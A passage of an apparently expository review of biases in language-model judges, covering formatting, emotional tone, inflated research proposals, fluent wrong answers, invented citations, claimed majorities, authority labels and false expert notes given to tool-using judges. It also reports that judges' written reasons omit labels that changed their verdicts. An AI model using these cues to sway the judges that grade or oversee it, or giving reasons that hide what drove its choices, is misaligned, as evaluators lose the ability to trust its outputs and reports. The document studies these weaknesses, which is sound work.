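| All | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
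| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Without ties, a score of +0.76 means that 88% of verdicts favor markdown and 12% favor prose. Soumik calls style the dominant bias and writes that it exceeds length bias in every judge, but in his own figures Llama's preference for longer answers (+0.44) is slightly stronger than its preference for markdown.

GPT-4o's overall score could be due to chance, since random choices in 100 comparisons would often give scores between about −0.20 and 0.20. Each topic's score is based on only 20 comparisons, which widens the range to ±0.44, so the evidence that GPT-4o prefers prose in creative writing is weak. The Gemini and Claude scores for mathematics and factual questions are far outside this range.

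These three judges prefer markdown much more in technical answers than in creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings, lists and code blocks help more in technical answers, so the judges may be responding partly to a real gain in readability. He still considers the preference a bias in every judge except GPT-4o, because two people who judged 30 of the same pairs favoured markdown much less.

The experiment compares fully formatted answers with plain ones, so it can't separate the effects of headings, bold type and lists on the judge. The results date from April to June 2025. Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so their rerun doesn't show whether judges in 2026 still prefer markdown.

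### Cheerful, sad, angry and fearful answers

To test tone, Lukassen and colleagues reused the CALM rewrites of 150 mathematics and science items. These rewrites were meant to keep the length and the conclusion. Each of the 1,193 test prompts pairs an emotional rewrite of one answer with the original version of the other. As in the padding test, the worse answer is correct but less clear.

The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer. The excess is per 100 verdicts, averaged over prompts where the better answer has the tone and prompts where the worse answer has it.

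| Judge | No emotional tone | Tone on the better answer | Tone on the worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 99% | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% | 35 |
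| Median typed decision model | 99% | 42% | 100% | 29 |

Every judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose the less clear answer when the clearer one was emotional. Newer judges were no less affected by tone than older ones, although the comparison includes only two older models. GPT-4o had no clear preference for markdown but heavily penalized emotional answers, so a judge can react differently to different kinds of style.

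The excess understates the effect of emotional tone because in half of the prompts the emotional answer is the worse one, which would lose anyway. This is why, by the excess, the typed decision models Perplexity Decider and Clef seem to react more to an invented citation on the better answer than to tone. When only the better answer is emotional, their accuracy falls by 59 and 58 points, compared with 38 and 34 for the citation. The accuracy of all eight typed decision models drops to between 22% and 49% in that condition.

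The median 2026 language model judge falls from 97% to 30%, a penalty of about 4.3 in the log-odds model used for padding, compared with 1.7 for padding itself. A penalty this large can overturn verdicts that were not close. Among the typed decision models, adding a tone to the better answer reversed about half of the verdicts given with a probability above 0.9.

Of the four emotional tones, cheerfulness changed the fewest verdicts. The median 2026 language model judge changed 44% of its verdicts when the better answer had a cheerful tone, compared with 75% for sadness, 76% for fear and 80% for anger. The median typed decision model changed 33% for cheerfulness and between 62% and 73% for the other three.

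### Scientific ideas in plain and inflated language

Inflated research proposals are more common in practice than emotional mathematics answers. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built SciStyleBench, a benchmark for judges that screen research ideas. They took 600 ideas from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences, and used DeepSeek-V3 to produce 15 variants of each.

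| Type of variant | Number | What the variants contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | The original text, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric |
| Style only | 5 | More words, a grand vision, greater certainty, emphasis on novelty, or emphasis on applications |
| Changed substance | 3 | Missing support, a logical flaw, or extra substantive information |
| Mixed | 4 | Combinations, such as missing support with a grand vision and claims of novelty |

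Six judges scored every variant for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did so without any background literature, with a fixed set of papers from the field, and with papers retrieved for the idea in question. Ji and colleagues then computed three measures:

- The style bias index is the average absolute difference between the score of a styled variant and that of the paraphrase. (The published formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both, but the two subtractions cancel.)
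- The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the idea with the stronger substance gets the higher score.
- The adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language scores higher than a weak one in persuasive language.

The style bias index has no sign, so it can't show whether a judge scores inflated language higher or lower. Random variation in the scores also raises the index, which does not subtract the variation that would occur if the same text were scored again. The other two measures count a tie as a failure.

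The table gives averages over the three background settings for the four general-purpose judges. The arrows show the change when the judge also gets the output of a style extractor, a small model that Ji and colleagues trained to identify a text's style and what the judge should discount.

| Judge | Style bias index | Substance recognition | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
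| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |
| Average | 0.57 → 0.50 | 50% → 76% | 55% → 90% |

Llama distorts the averages. When it is excluded, the average index without the extractor is 0.43, and the other two measures are 62% and 70%. The extractor lowered the average index but made the scores of Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2 more sensitive to style. The extractor's large gains on substance may partly come from learning to recognise how the benchmark produces its hollow and flawed variants, which would help less on ideas written by people.

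A low style bias index can be misleading. OpenReviewer, a Llama model retrained to review papers, had an index of 0.08 on the fixed set of papers, but it never gave the stronger idea a higher score. Its index was low because it gave nearly everything the same score.

Ji and colleagues also ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared each ranking with that of the plain versions. Different ideas made up 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30. Every idea in a ranking had the same style, so a uniform bonus for grand language would cancel out. In a real pool that mixes inflated and plain proposals, style could change the selection more.

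### Could the penalty be a fair judgement of clarity?

The objection that judges may be penalizing lost clarity rather than emotion is especially strong for the CALM items, where one answer is better than the other because it is clearer and more coherent. If a rewrite makes the better answer less clear, a judge can be correct to choose the other one.

SciStyleBench provides some support for the objection. Style changed the clarity score most, by 1.19 points on average, followed by the feasibility score, by 0.70. If these figures come from the same runs as the overall index, the other three scores moved by only about 0.31. Clarity is also the one criterion that a change of wording can legitimately affect. Two annotators who checked a sample of the rewrites also found that about 7% had changed the substance and about 10% had changed the perceived quality. The latter figure was 17.5% for the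 variant that combined a grand vision, novelty claims and applications.

As with padding, different judges tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts. When tone flipped one 2026 language model judge's verdict, it flipped another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first verdict stayed the same. Much of this overlap arises because the judges nearly always flip when the tone is on the better answer and almost never when it is on the worse one. If their flips were related only through which answer carried the tone and which tone it was, the figures would be about 70% and 16%. In the statistical model that Lukassen and colleagues fitted, the prompt explains 90% of the variation in these judges' flips, but the model has no separate term for which answer carries the tone. The remaining overlap is much smaller, though it may still be a sign of damaged rewrites.

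Some evidence suggests that the judges also penalize tone itself. Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models about each of the six criteria separately. An emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of winning on accuracy by 0.25 on average, almost as much as on helpfulness (0.26), although the rewrites were supposed to keep the facts. The evidence is limited because most cues shifted all six probabilities by similar amounts, so the models may be repeating one general preference for all six criteria. In the angry answer about the two cars, every step of the calculation is still there and easy to follow. A user might still prefer a less clear answer to one that treats the question as stupid, and a judge that shares this preference is not making a mistake about helpfulness. The penalty for cheerfulness is harder to defend in this way.

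To separate the two effects, a researcher could write each answer in four versions: clear and neutral, clear and emotional, muddled and neutral, and muddled and emotional. Putting the emotion in sentences before and after the explanation would leave the reasoning intact. People who don't know the purpose of the study would rate the clarity of each version, and the judges would compare the versions in both orders, with ties allowed. Leaving out the ties, the researcher could fit

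log-odds that X beats Y = κ × (clarity of X − clarity of Y) + τ × (emotion of X − emotion of Y),

where emotion is 1 for an emotional version and 0 for a neutral one. If τ is close to zero, the judges punish only the loss of clarity. If τ is clearly negative, they punish the tone even when clarity is equal. Fitting the same equation to people's choices between the same versions would show whether readers share that preference.

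## Fluent wrong answers against plain correct ones

A researcher can pair a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one and count how often the judge picks the wrong one. Picking the wrong answer is clearly a mistake, whereas it is debatable whether a judge is mistaken to prefer the tidier or calmer of two answers with the same content.

### One question in three pairings

Suppose a user asks what a €100 coat costs after a 20% price rise and then a 20% discount. The correct answer is €96, because the discount applies to €120.

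- Plain and correct: "96 euros. 20% off 120 is 96."
- Polished and wrong: "Great question! The price first rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. These changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel out, and the coat costs exactly €100."

A judge may pick a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one because it favors polish or because it makes the same error as the wrong answer. To separate these causes, the researcher also needs a polished correct answer and a plain wrong one. In the log-odds model used for padding, let Δ now be the judge's advantage for the correct answer and γ its bonus for polish. The correct answer wins with probability σ(Δ − γ) if only the wrong answer is polished, σ(Δ) if the styles match, and σ(Δ + γ) if only the correct answer is polished.

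Let Δ be a judge's log-odds of picking the correct answer when both answers are equally polished, and let γ be the shift in log-odds toward an answer when only that answer is polished. A judge with Δ = 1 and γ = 1.5 picks the correct answer 38% of the time when only the wrong answer is polished, 73% when both are equally polished, and 92% when only the correct answer is polished. Half the difference in log-odds between the first and third pairings gives γ. The first pairing alone cannot distinguish this judge from one that ignores polish but is bad at percentages.

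### Early tests with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Wu and Aji proposed rating accuracy separately from other qualities. This improved the language models' evaluations, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'.

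*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of outputs. One output in each pair follows the user's instruction, while the other does not but may have a more engaging tone. Human experts agreed with one another on 94% of the pairs, and no combination of judge and prompt did as well. Most of the pairs were chosen or written to mislead a judge, so judges fail more often on LLMBar than they would on ordinary answers.

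### Mathematics judges in 2024

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, studied errors that arose naturally. Eight open models solved problems from three mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice questions) and MATH (competition problems). The same models then judged pairs of solutions, in both orders, and had to say whether both were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. Random guessing would therefore be right 25% of the time.

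The table shows accuracy on pairs with exactly one correct solution for five of the judges, under the names in the paper's results. (The paper's description of its models gives a different list.)

| Judge | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 77% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52% | 44% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 24% | 23% |

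These averages combine very different results. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the correct solution came from the model that was better at the benchmark overall, but was often below 20% when it came from the weaker model. Stephan and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincingly and that this misleads the judges.

A judge that recognised the better model's writing and ignored the mathematics could still look competent. Suppose one model solves 80% of the problems and the other 60%, independently. The stronger model alone is right on 32% of the problems, and the weaker model alone on 12%. A judge that always picked the stronger model would be right on 73% of the pairs with exactly one correct solution, about as often as the best judges in the table.

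To test for such shortcuts, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from surface features of the two solutions. Classifiers that used only sequences of word types, such as noun and verb, predicted 69–73% of the verdicts of four large judges, and those that used word frequencies predicted 71–76%. The researchers conclude that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning, but these results don't establish that. Some verdicts are more common than others, so always guessing the most common one would also predict many of them. Word patterns can also reveal which benchmark a solution belongs to or which model wrote it, and both are related to whether the solution is correct.

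Shared mistakes could also explain the judge's low accuracy when only the weaker model is right. A strong model got these problems wrong, and a judge of similar ability may make the same mistake when it checks the solution. Rewriting the weaker model's correct solution in the stronger model's style, with the same steps, would separate the two explanations. Stephan and colleagues did not run this experiment.

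Whatever its cause, the preference for stronger models affects some uses of judges more than others. The large judges' overall verdicts consistently identified the better of two models, because favouring the stronger model gives the right ranking. Choosing individual answers worked much less well. The solutions picked by Llama 3.1 70B were on average only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than those of the better candidate model, and the gain for Qwen 2.5 14B was 0.9 points. For all four large judges, choosing between answers was on average no more accurate than having the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers.

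### A correct result with broken reasoning

An answer can also reach the correct result by reasoning that makes no sense. CALM's fallacy oversight test uses 500 pairs of answers to check whether judges notice this. In a problem about the price of a pen, the rewritten version of the better answer mentions "quantum shopping" and a dragon's scale before correctly concluding that the pen costs $1. The other answer uses slang but reasons correctly, so a judge that preferred the original should switch to the other answer.

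The first two columns of the table come from Ye and colleagues. The last applies the rerun's correction for chance to their figures.

| Judge | Verdict changes after the rewrite | Verdict stays the same on repetition | Flaws overlooked beyond chance, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91.7% | 99.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 93.5% | 99.4% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96.9% | 99.0% | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 | 97.9% | 97.0% | −0.9 |
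| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 99.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 1.4 |

The measure counts some correct verdicts as failures. A judge that preferred the slang answer before the rewrite should still prefer it afterwards, but CALM counts the unchanged verdict as an overlooked flaw. In the October 2026 rerun, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which CALM calls ChatGPT, picked the worse answer in 14% of the unaltered pairs, so its 8 overlooked flaws per 100 may all be correct verdicts. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the worse answer in 6% of them and would score an excess of about 5 even if it never chose a nonsensical answer. Counting how often a judge picks the nonsensical answer would avoid the problem.

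Lukassen and colleagues reran the test on the same 500 pairs. The median typed decision model lowered its probability for the rewritten answer by 0.83. Judging by the published counts, at most one of the eight models overlooked enough flaws to meet the criterion for a bias. The researchers say the 2026 language model judges differ from the two older ones mainly in how they treat an answer's presentation. GPT-4o already had little room to improve on this test.

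High scores on this test are weak evidence that a judge can catch subtle errors. The rewriting prompt called for reasoning "as convoluted and incorrect as possible", and a judge can reject an answer that mentions a dragon's scale without checking any arithmetic. A harder test would change only one step, for example by applying the discount to the wrong price.

Judges may also reject a broken answer without identifying what is wrong with it. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 examine judging prompts and name any bias they contained. GPT-4-Turbo identified broken reasoning in only 52% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 46%, and in nearly all the other cases they named a different bias. They recognised a claim of majority support in 100% and 92% of cases, respectively.

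### Correct and incorrect answers on JudgeBench

JudgeBench tests subtler errors. Norman and colleagues measured how often 21 judges agreed with its correctness labels, using Cohen's κ to correct for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so a judge that is right 81% of the time has a κ of (0.81 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.62, and one that guesses has a κ of 0. The table compares eight of the judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, whose labels record human experts' preferences.

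| Judge | Released | Agreement on JudgeBench | κ on JudgeBench | κ on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 0.465 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 81.7% | 0.633 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 0.511 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 0.489 |
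| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 69.6% | 0.372 | 0.376 |

Among the 21 judges, the average κ on JudgeBench was 0.30 for models released in 2024, 0.55 for 2025 and 0.69 for 2026. On MT-Bench, the averages were 0.43, 0.44 and 0.46. Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting which answer people prefer. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a developer who validated it only against human preferences would miss its weakness on correctness.

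The improvement is uneven. GPT-5.4-mini does little better than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. GPT-5.4 might well score higher with its built-in reasoning switched on.

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, too few to show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 is the better judge. Gemini has the higher agreement and Claude the higher κ, which suggests that the two measures are calculated from different sets of verdicts, perhaps because one leaves out ties. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of its questions in training.

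### What better checking implies about style

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from pairs of answers by the same model, so the right and wrong answers in a pair tend to have a similar style. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether judges prefer fluent wrong answers to plain correct ones. In the model above, JudgeBench estimates σ(Δ) but gives no information about γ.

The next table treats three judges' agreement on JudgeBench as σ(Δ) and assumes that all three add the same bonus for polish, γ = 1. The bonus is invented, so the last two columns are only illustrative.

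| Judge | Correct answer wins, same style | Plain correct answer beats polished wrong one | Polished answer beats an equally good plain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 42% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 61% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 89% | 73% |

A judge that can check an answer can rely less on surface signs, so its preference for polished writing causes fewer errors. But the preference can remain just as strong, and it still affects the judge's choice when checking cannot decide between two answers. This happens when both are correct, and on the many questions that have no checkable answer, such as which of two travel plans is more appealing.

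Recent evidence fits this distinction. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Lukassen et al.) found that Jev, which writes out no reasoning, came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, but fell behind on mathematics and code. Jev did not prefer longer answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the rejected answer was written more elaborately.

DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with 79% of the JudgeBench labels, but its adversarial win rate was 63% on the research ideas in SciStyleBench, where a judge cannot look up the right answer. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second counts ties as failures.

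A second judge may not catch the first one's errors. Lukassen and colleagues cite Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), a study of rubric grading in which language model judges repeated about 96% of the wrong verdicts that Jev gave with the most confidence. If judges make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

Judges may also favour fluent text because it is predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. The judges scored low-perplexity texts higher than human raters did, whether or not the judges had written them. The study covers older judges and shows only a correlation, so something else about predictable texts may explain the higher scores. Predictability can also be a sign of truth, since a well-known fact is often more predictable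 to a model than a random falsehood. It misleads when the wrong answer is a common misconception, such as the belief that a 20% rise and a 20% discount cancel out.

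## Planted cues about authority, popularity and source

A judge that cannot check an answer may rely on cues such as a cited source or a remark that most people liked the answer. Researchers test for this by planting such a cue and seeing whether the verdict changes. The wording of the two answers stays the same or gains only a citation, so the test avoids much of the uncertainty that comes with padding an answer or rewriting its tone. But a genuine expert opinion or good source is real evidence, and the judge usually cannot tell that the researchers made up the planted one.

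### How far a label moves a verdict

Some studies attach a label to each answer, then swap the labels and leave the answers in place. The verdict shift rate is

shift = P(first answer wins | label favours the first) − P(first answer wins | label favours the second).

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit. GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when labels attributed it to a human expert and the second to an unknown source. With the labels swapped, it picked the first answer 44% of the time, a drop of 18 percentage points.

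The paper describes the measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates a net difference, in which flips towards one label cancel flips towards the other. With 100 pairs, a shift below 6 points could be due to chance even if every flip went the same way. The measure also compares the two labels only with each other, not with an unlabelled prompt, so it can't show whether "expert" helps an answer or "unknown" hurts it.

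### Invented citations

Ye and colleagues found in CALM that judges favoured answers with citations. Lukassen and colleagues tested seven language model judges in October 2026 and found that only GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured such answers. The other six, including GPT-4o, penalised them.

The researchers attached an invented book, web address or quotation to one answer in each of 150 pairs from public preference data. For a question about the last step in the life of a bird that hatches, grows up and leaves its nest, they added a quotation in which Nelson Mandela repeats one of the answers in a 1994 interview and calls it a metaphor for autonomy. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

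| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Median typed decision model | 66% | 81% | 41% |

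The cue raises the typed decision models' accuracy from 66% to 81%, but it cuts their accuracy to 41% when it is on the better answer, so the rise does not mean that the models got better at recognising quality.

In the log-odds model used for padding and tone, a single penalty of about 1.45 fits the median 2026 language model judge. The judge's accuracy is 67% without a citation, and the penalty predicts 90% and 32% for the two citation placements, close to the observed 89% and 31%. The penalty is slightly smaller than the one for padding (1.7) and far smaller than the one for tone (4.3), but it changes many verdicts because these pairs are close even without a citation.

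Quotations lowered the typed decision models' probabilities most, by 0.17 on the worse answer and 0.25 on the better one. Web addresses lowered them by 0.10 and 0.13.

### Whether distrust of an invented citation is a bias

All five language model judges from 2026 penalize the better answer when it has a citation. Under the rule that Lukassen and colleagues use, this penalty is a bias, but they leave open whether it is a mistake.

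An invented source is a false statement, and the judge's instructions list accuracy among the criteria. A strong model may well know that Mandela never explained the life of birds this way, and a reader who noticed would trust the answer less. Adding the quotation would then make the better answer worse, so it might no longer be the better one. Some of the question sets also contain role play and programming tasks, where almost any citation would be out of place.

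Other evidence suggests that the judges are reacting to how the citation looks. Kev 4B, a small typed decision model, is unlikely to be able to distinguish real books from fake ones, yet it fell from 63% to 42% when the citation was on the better answer. The template also gives the citations an odd form, with a book title followed by the word "topic" and a list of keywords. If judges penalise this form, they may penalise genuine references too.

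Testing this would take four versions of each answer: one with no citation, one with a real and relevant source, one with a real but irrelevant source, and one with an invented source. Marking down only the last two would be reasonable, but a judge that also marks down the real, relevant source is biased against citations.

### Claimed majorities

In 2024, Koo and colleagues introduced CoBBLEr, an early benchmark of six cognitive biases in judges. One was the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow a claimed majority. According to Lukassen and colleagues, judges showed signs of bias in about 40% of the benchmark's comparisons.

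In the 2026 rerun, a sentence after the two answers says that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people prefer the worse one. This changed 15 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3 for GPT-4o and between 1 and 6 for the five 2026 models. None of those five meets the criterion for a bias, but the evidence does not show that they ignore the claim. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B both have an excess of 6, with confidence intervals that reach 9, and would count as biased if the threshold were 2 instead of 5.

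Five of the eight typed decision models do meet the criterion.

| Typed decision model | Verdicts changed by a claimed majority, per 100 beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Clef | 27 |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 |
| Jev | 20 |
| Kev | 19 |
| Clef Flash | 12 |
| D1 | 7 |
| Tev1 | 4 |
| Solar Decide | 3 |

Clef and Perplexity Decider changed far more verdicts than their parent, Qwen3.8-27B, so most of the effect came from the conversion into a typed decision model or from the way the operator queries it. The share of verdicts that the median typed decision model kept fell from 87% to 80% when the claimed majority rose from 60% to 90%.

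Adding a sentence to the prompt does not by itself explain the effect. A neutral note saying that one assistant identifies as a software engineer changed a median of 4 verdicts per 100 in these models. Notes naming groups such as refugees or Muslims changed a median of 3, so the named identity made no measurable difference.

Ignoring a majority is not always right. If 90% of readers really preferred one of two poems, that would be good evidence of which one another reader would enjoy, though a similar majority would be weak evidence about which of two proofs is correct. The researchers always said that the majority preferred the worse answer, so following it could only make the judge less accurate, but the judge is not told this in the prompt.

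### Famous model names

The rerun tested famous names by putting the name of a strong recent model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, on the worse answer and the name of an old or weak model, such as Llama-2-7B, on the better one.

Three typed decision models met the criterion for a bias, but no language model judge of 2026 did. Tev1 changed the most verdicts, 21 per 100 beyond chance. The share of its verdicts for the famous name rose by 13 points, so roughly 17 of those changes went towards that name and 4 went away from it.

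For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the names changed 10 verdicts per 100 beyond chance but raised the famous model's share by only 1 point, because the changes went almost equally in both directions. The labels affected the judge's verdicts without consistently favoring the stronger model, which the number of changed verdicts alone doesn't show.

### Labels for experts, people, machines and dates

*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with labels crediting an answer to a human, a language model or an unknown source. On the ELI5 pairs, GPT-4o shifted 7 points towards "human" over "unknown", 4 towards "human" over "language model", and 4 towards "language model" over "unknown". With the 18-point shift towards "expert" over "unknown", the ranking from most to least favoured is expert, human, language model, unknown.

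The ranking is uncertain because the researchers compared "expert" only with "unknown", never with "human", and the two shifts of 4 points could be due to chance. The evidence for a preference for human authors is stronger on 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark, where GPT-4o shifted by 16 points towards "human" over "language model" and Gemini by 22.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more labels. The table shows the shift on the LitBench stories and, in brackets, the share of written reasons that mention the label.

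| Judge | "Human" over "language model" | "Written in 2025" over "written in 1950" | "Educated" over "uneducated" author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 (0%) | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 (1.5%) | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 (0%) | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 (0%) | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 (0%) | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

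All six judges favoured authors labelled as human, recent or educated, but by very different amounts. Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction.

Preferring recent answers can be sensible for factual questions, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. GPT-4o's date shift was indeed larger on ELI5 (30 points) than on the stories (16). But a story doesn't get worse with age, so Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points is hard to defend. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show whether newer ones still respond to such labels. The small effect of model names on the 2026 judges suggests they may respond less.

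### Endorsements from people of different rank

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether models are influenced more by endorsements from people with more expertise. Eleven models answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, rather than judging pairs of answers. A one-line hint said which option a person with a given level of expertise thought was right. In medicine, this person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Each question appeared once without a hint and eight times with one, so that every person endorsed both a right and a wrong option.

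The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without a hint, the model answered 54.3% correctly.

| Who gives the hint | Accuracy with a right hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
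| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The model nearly always follows the physician's hint. If right and wrong hints were equally common, accuracy with the physician's hint would be 55.6%, hardly better than with no hint. The model also became more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong option. The students' right hints lowered accuracy in these figures, but the paper's text says that the gain from a first-year student's hint is close to zero.

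Higher-ranked authorities had more influence on most of the models, but not all. Qwen-2.5-14B became more accurate on the mathematics questions even when the hint was wrong. It had answered only 29.5% of them correctly without a hint, so its baseline may be a poor measure of what it can do. The researchers read the models' probabilities for the options directly instead of having them write text. This makes the results repeatable, but models built to reason before answering probably did not do so. The finding that reasoning does not protect against authority therefore needs a test in which the models reason.

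Giving more weight to a physician than to a student is reasonable, but in this experiment the hint gets too much weight when it contradicts what the model would otherwise answer.

### What the written reasons reveal

A judge's written reasons may not reveal that a cue influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never mentioned a label in their reasons, in any condition. They cited qualities such as clarity or completeness, even when the label had changed the verdict.

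A mention rate of zero is not always surprising. When swapping the labels flips a verdict, only one of the two verdicts can differ from what the judge would have chosen without labels. GPT-4o's 16-point shift on the stories therefore means that the labels changed at least 16 of 200 verdicts, so a judge that explained its verdicts accurately would have mentioned the labels in at least 8% of its reasons. A 4-point shift would require only 2%, so a rate of zero there proves little. The prompt may also have discouraged any mention of the labels, since it asks why the chosen answer is better, considering correctness and clarity.

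A label can affect a judge's verdict even when the judge mentions it. On the ELI5 pairs, Marioriyad and colleagues found that Gemma 3 named the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, yet their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points. Both models also often named the author's ethnicity (25% and 46%), although this label shifted their verdicts by only 0 and −3 points. A judge's stated reasons can therefore omit labels that affected its verdict and include labels that had little or no effect. On the stories, the models almost never mentioned the labels, but their verdicts still shifted.

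Lukassen and colleagues print a reply about the distance to Paris in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the claimed majority but disregards it because popularity is not a measure of accuracy. A careful judge should treat the claim this way, but this is a single reply, and such claims still changed about 6 of this judge's verdicts per 100 beyond chance.

### Judges that can use tools

Some judges can query databases, run tests and open files to check whether an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, has done what the user asked. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (*Grounded but Not Immune*, 2026) tested whether this ability protects a judge from a false note. They used five sets of tasks, involving databases, files, web research, command-line work and software repairs, with separate checks that supply the correct verdict.

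Four judges assessed each task three times without a note, and the majority counted as the verdict. They then assessed it three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict. The table pools all five sets, and the percentages in its middle two columns are computed from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right | Accuracy if a false note contradicts every right verdict |
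|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% (287 of 747) | 65% (150 of 232) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% (78 of 731) | 33% (81 of 247) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% (169 of 707) | 46% (126 of 273) | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% (196 of 691) | 42% (120 of 289) | 50.5% |

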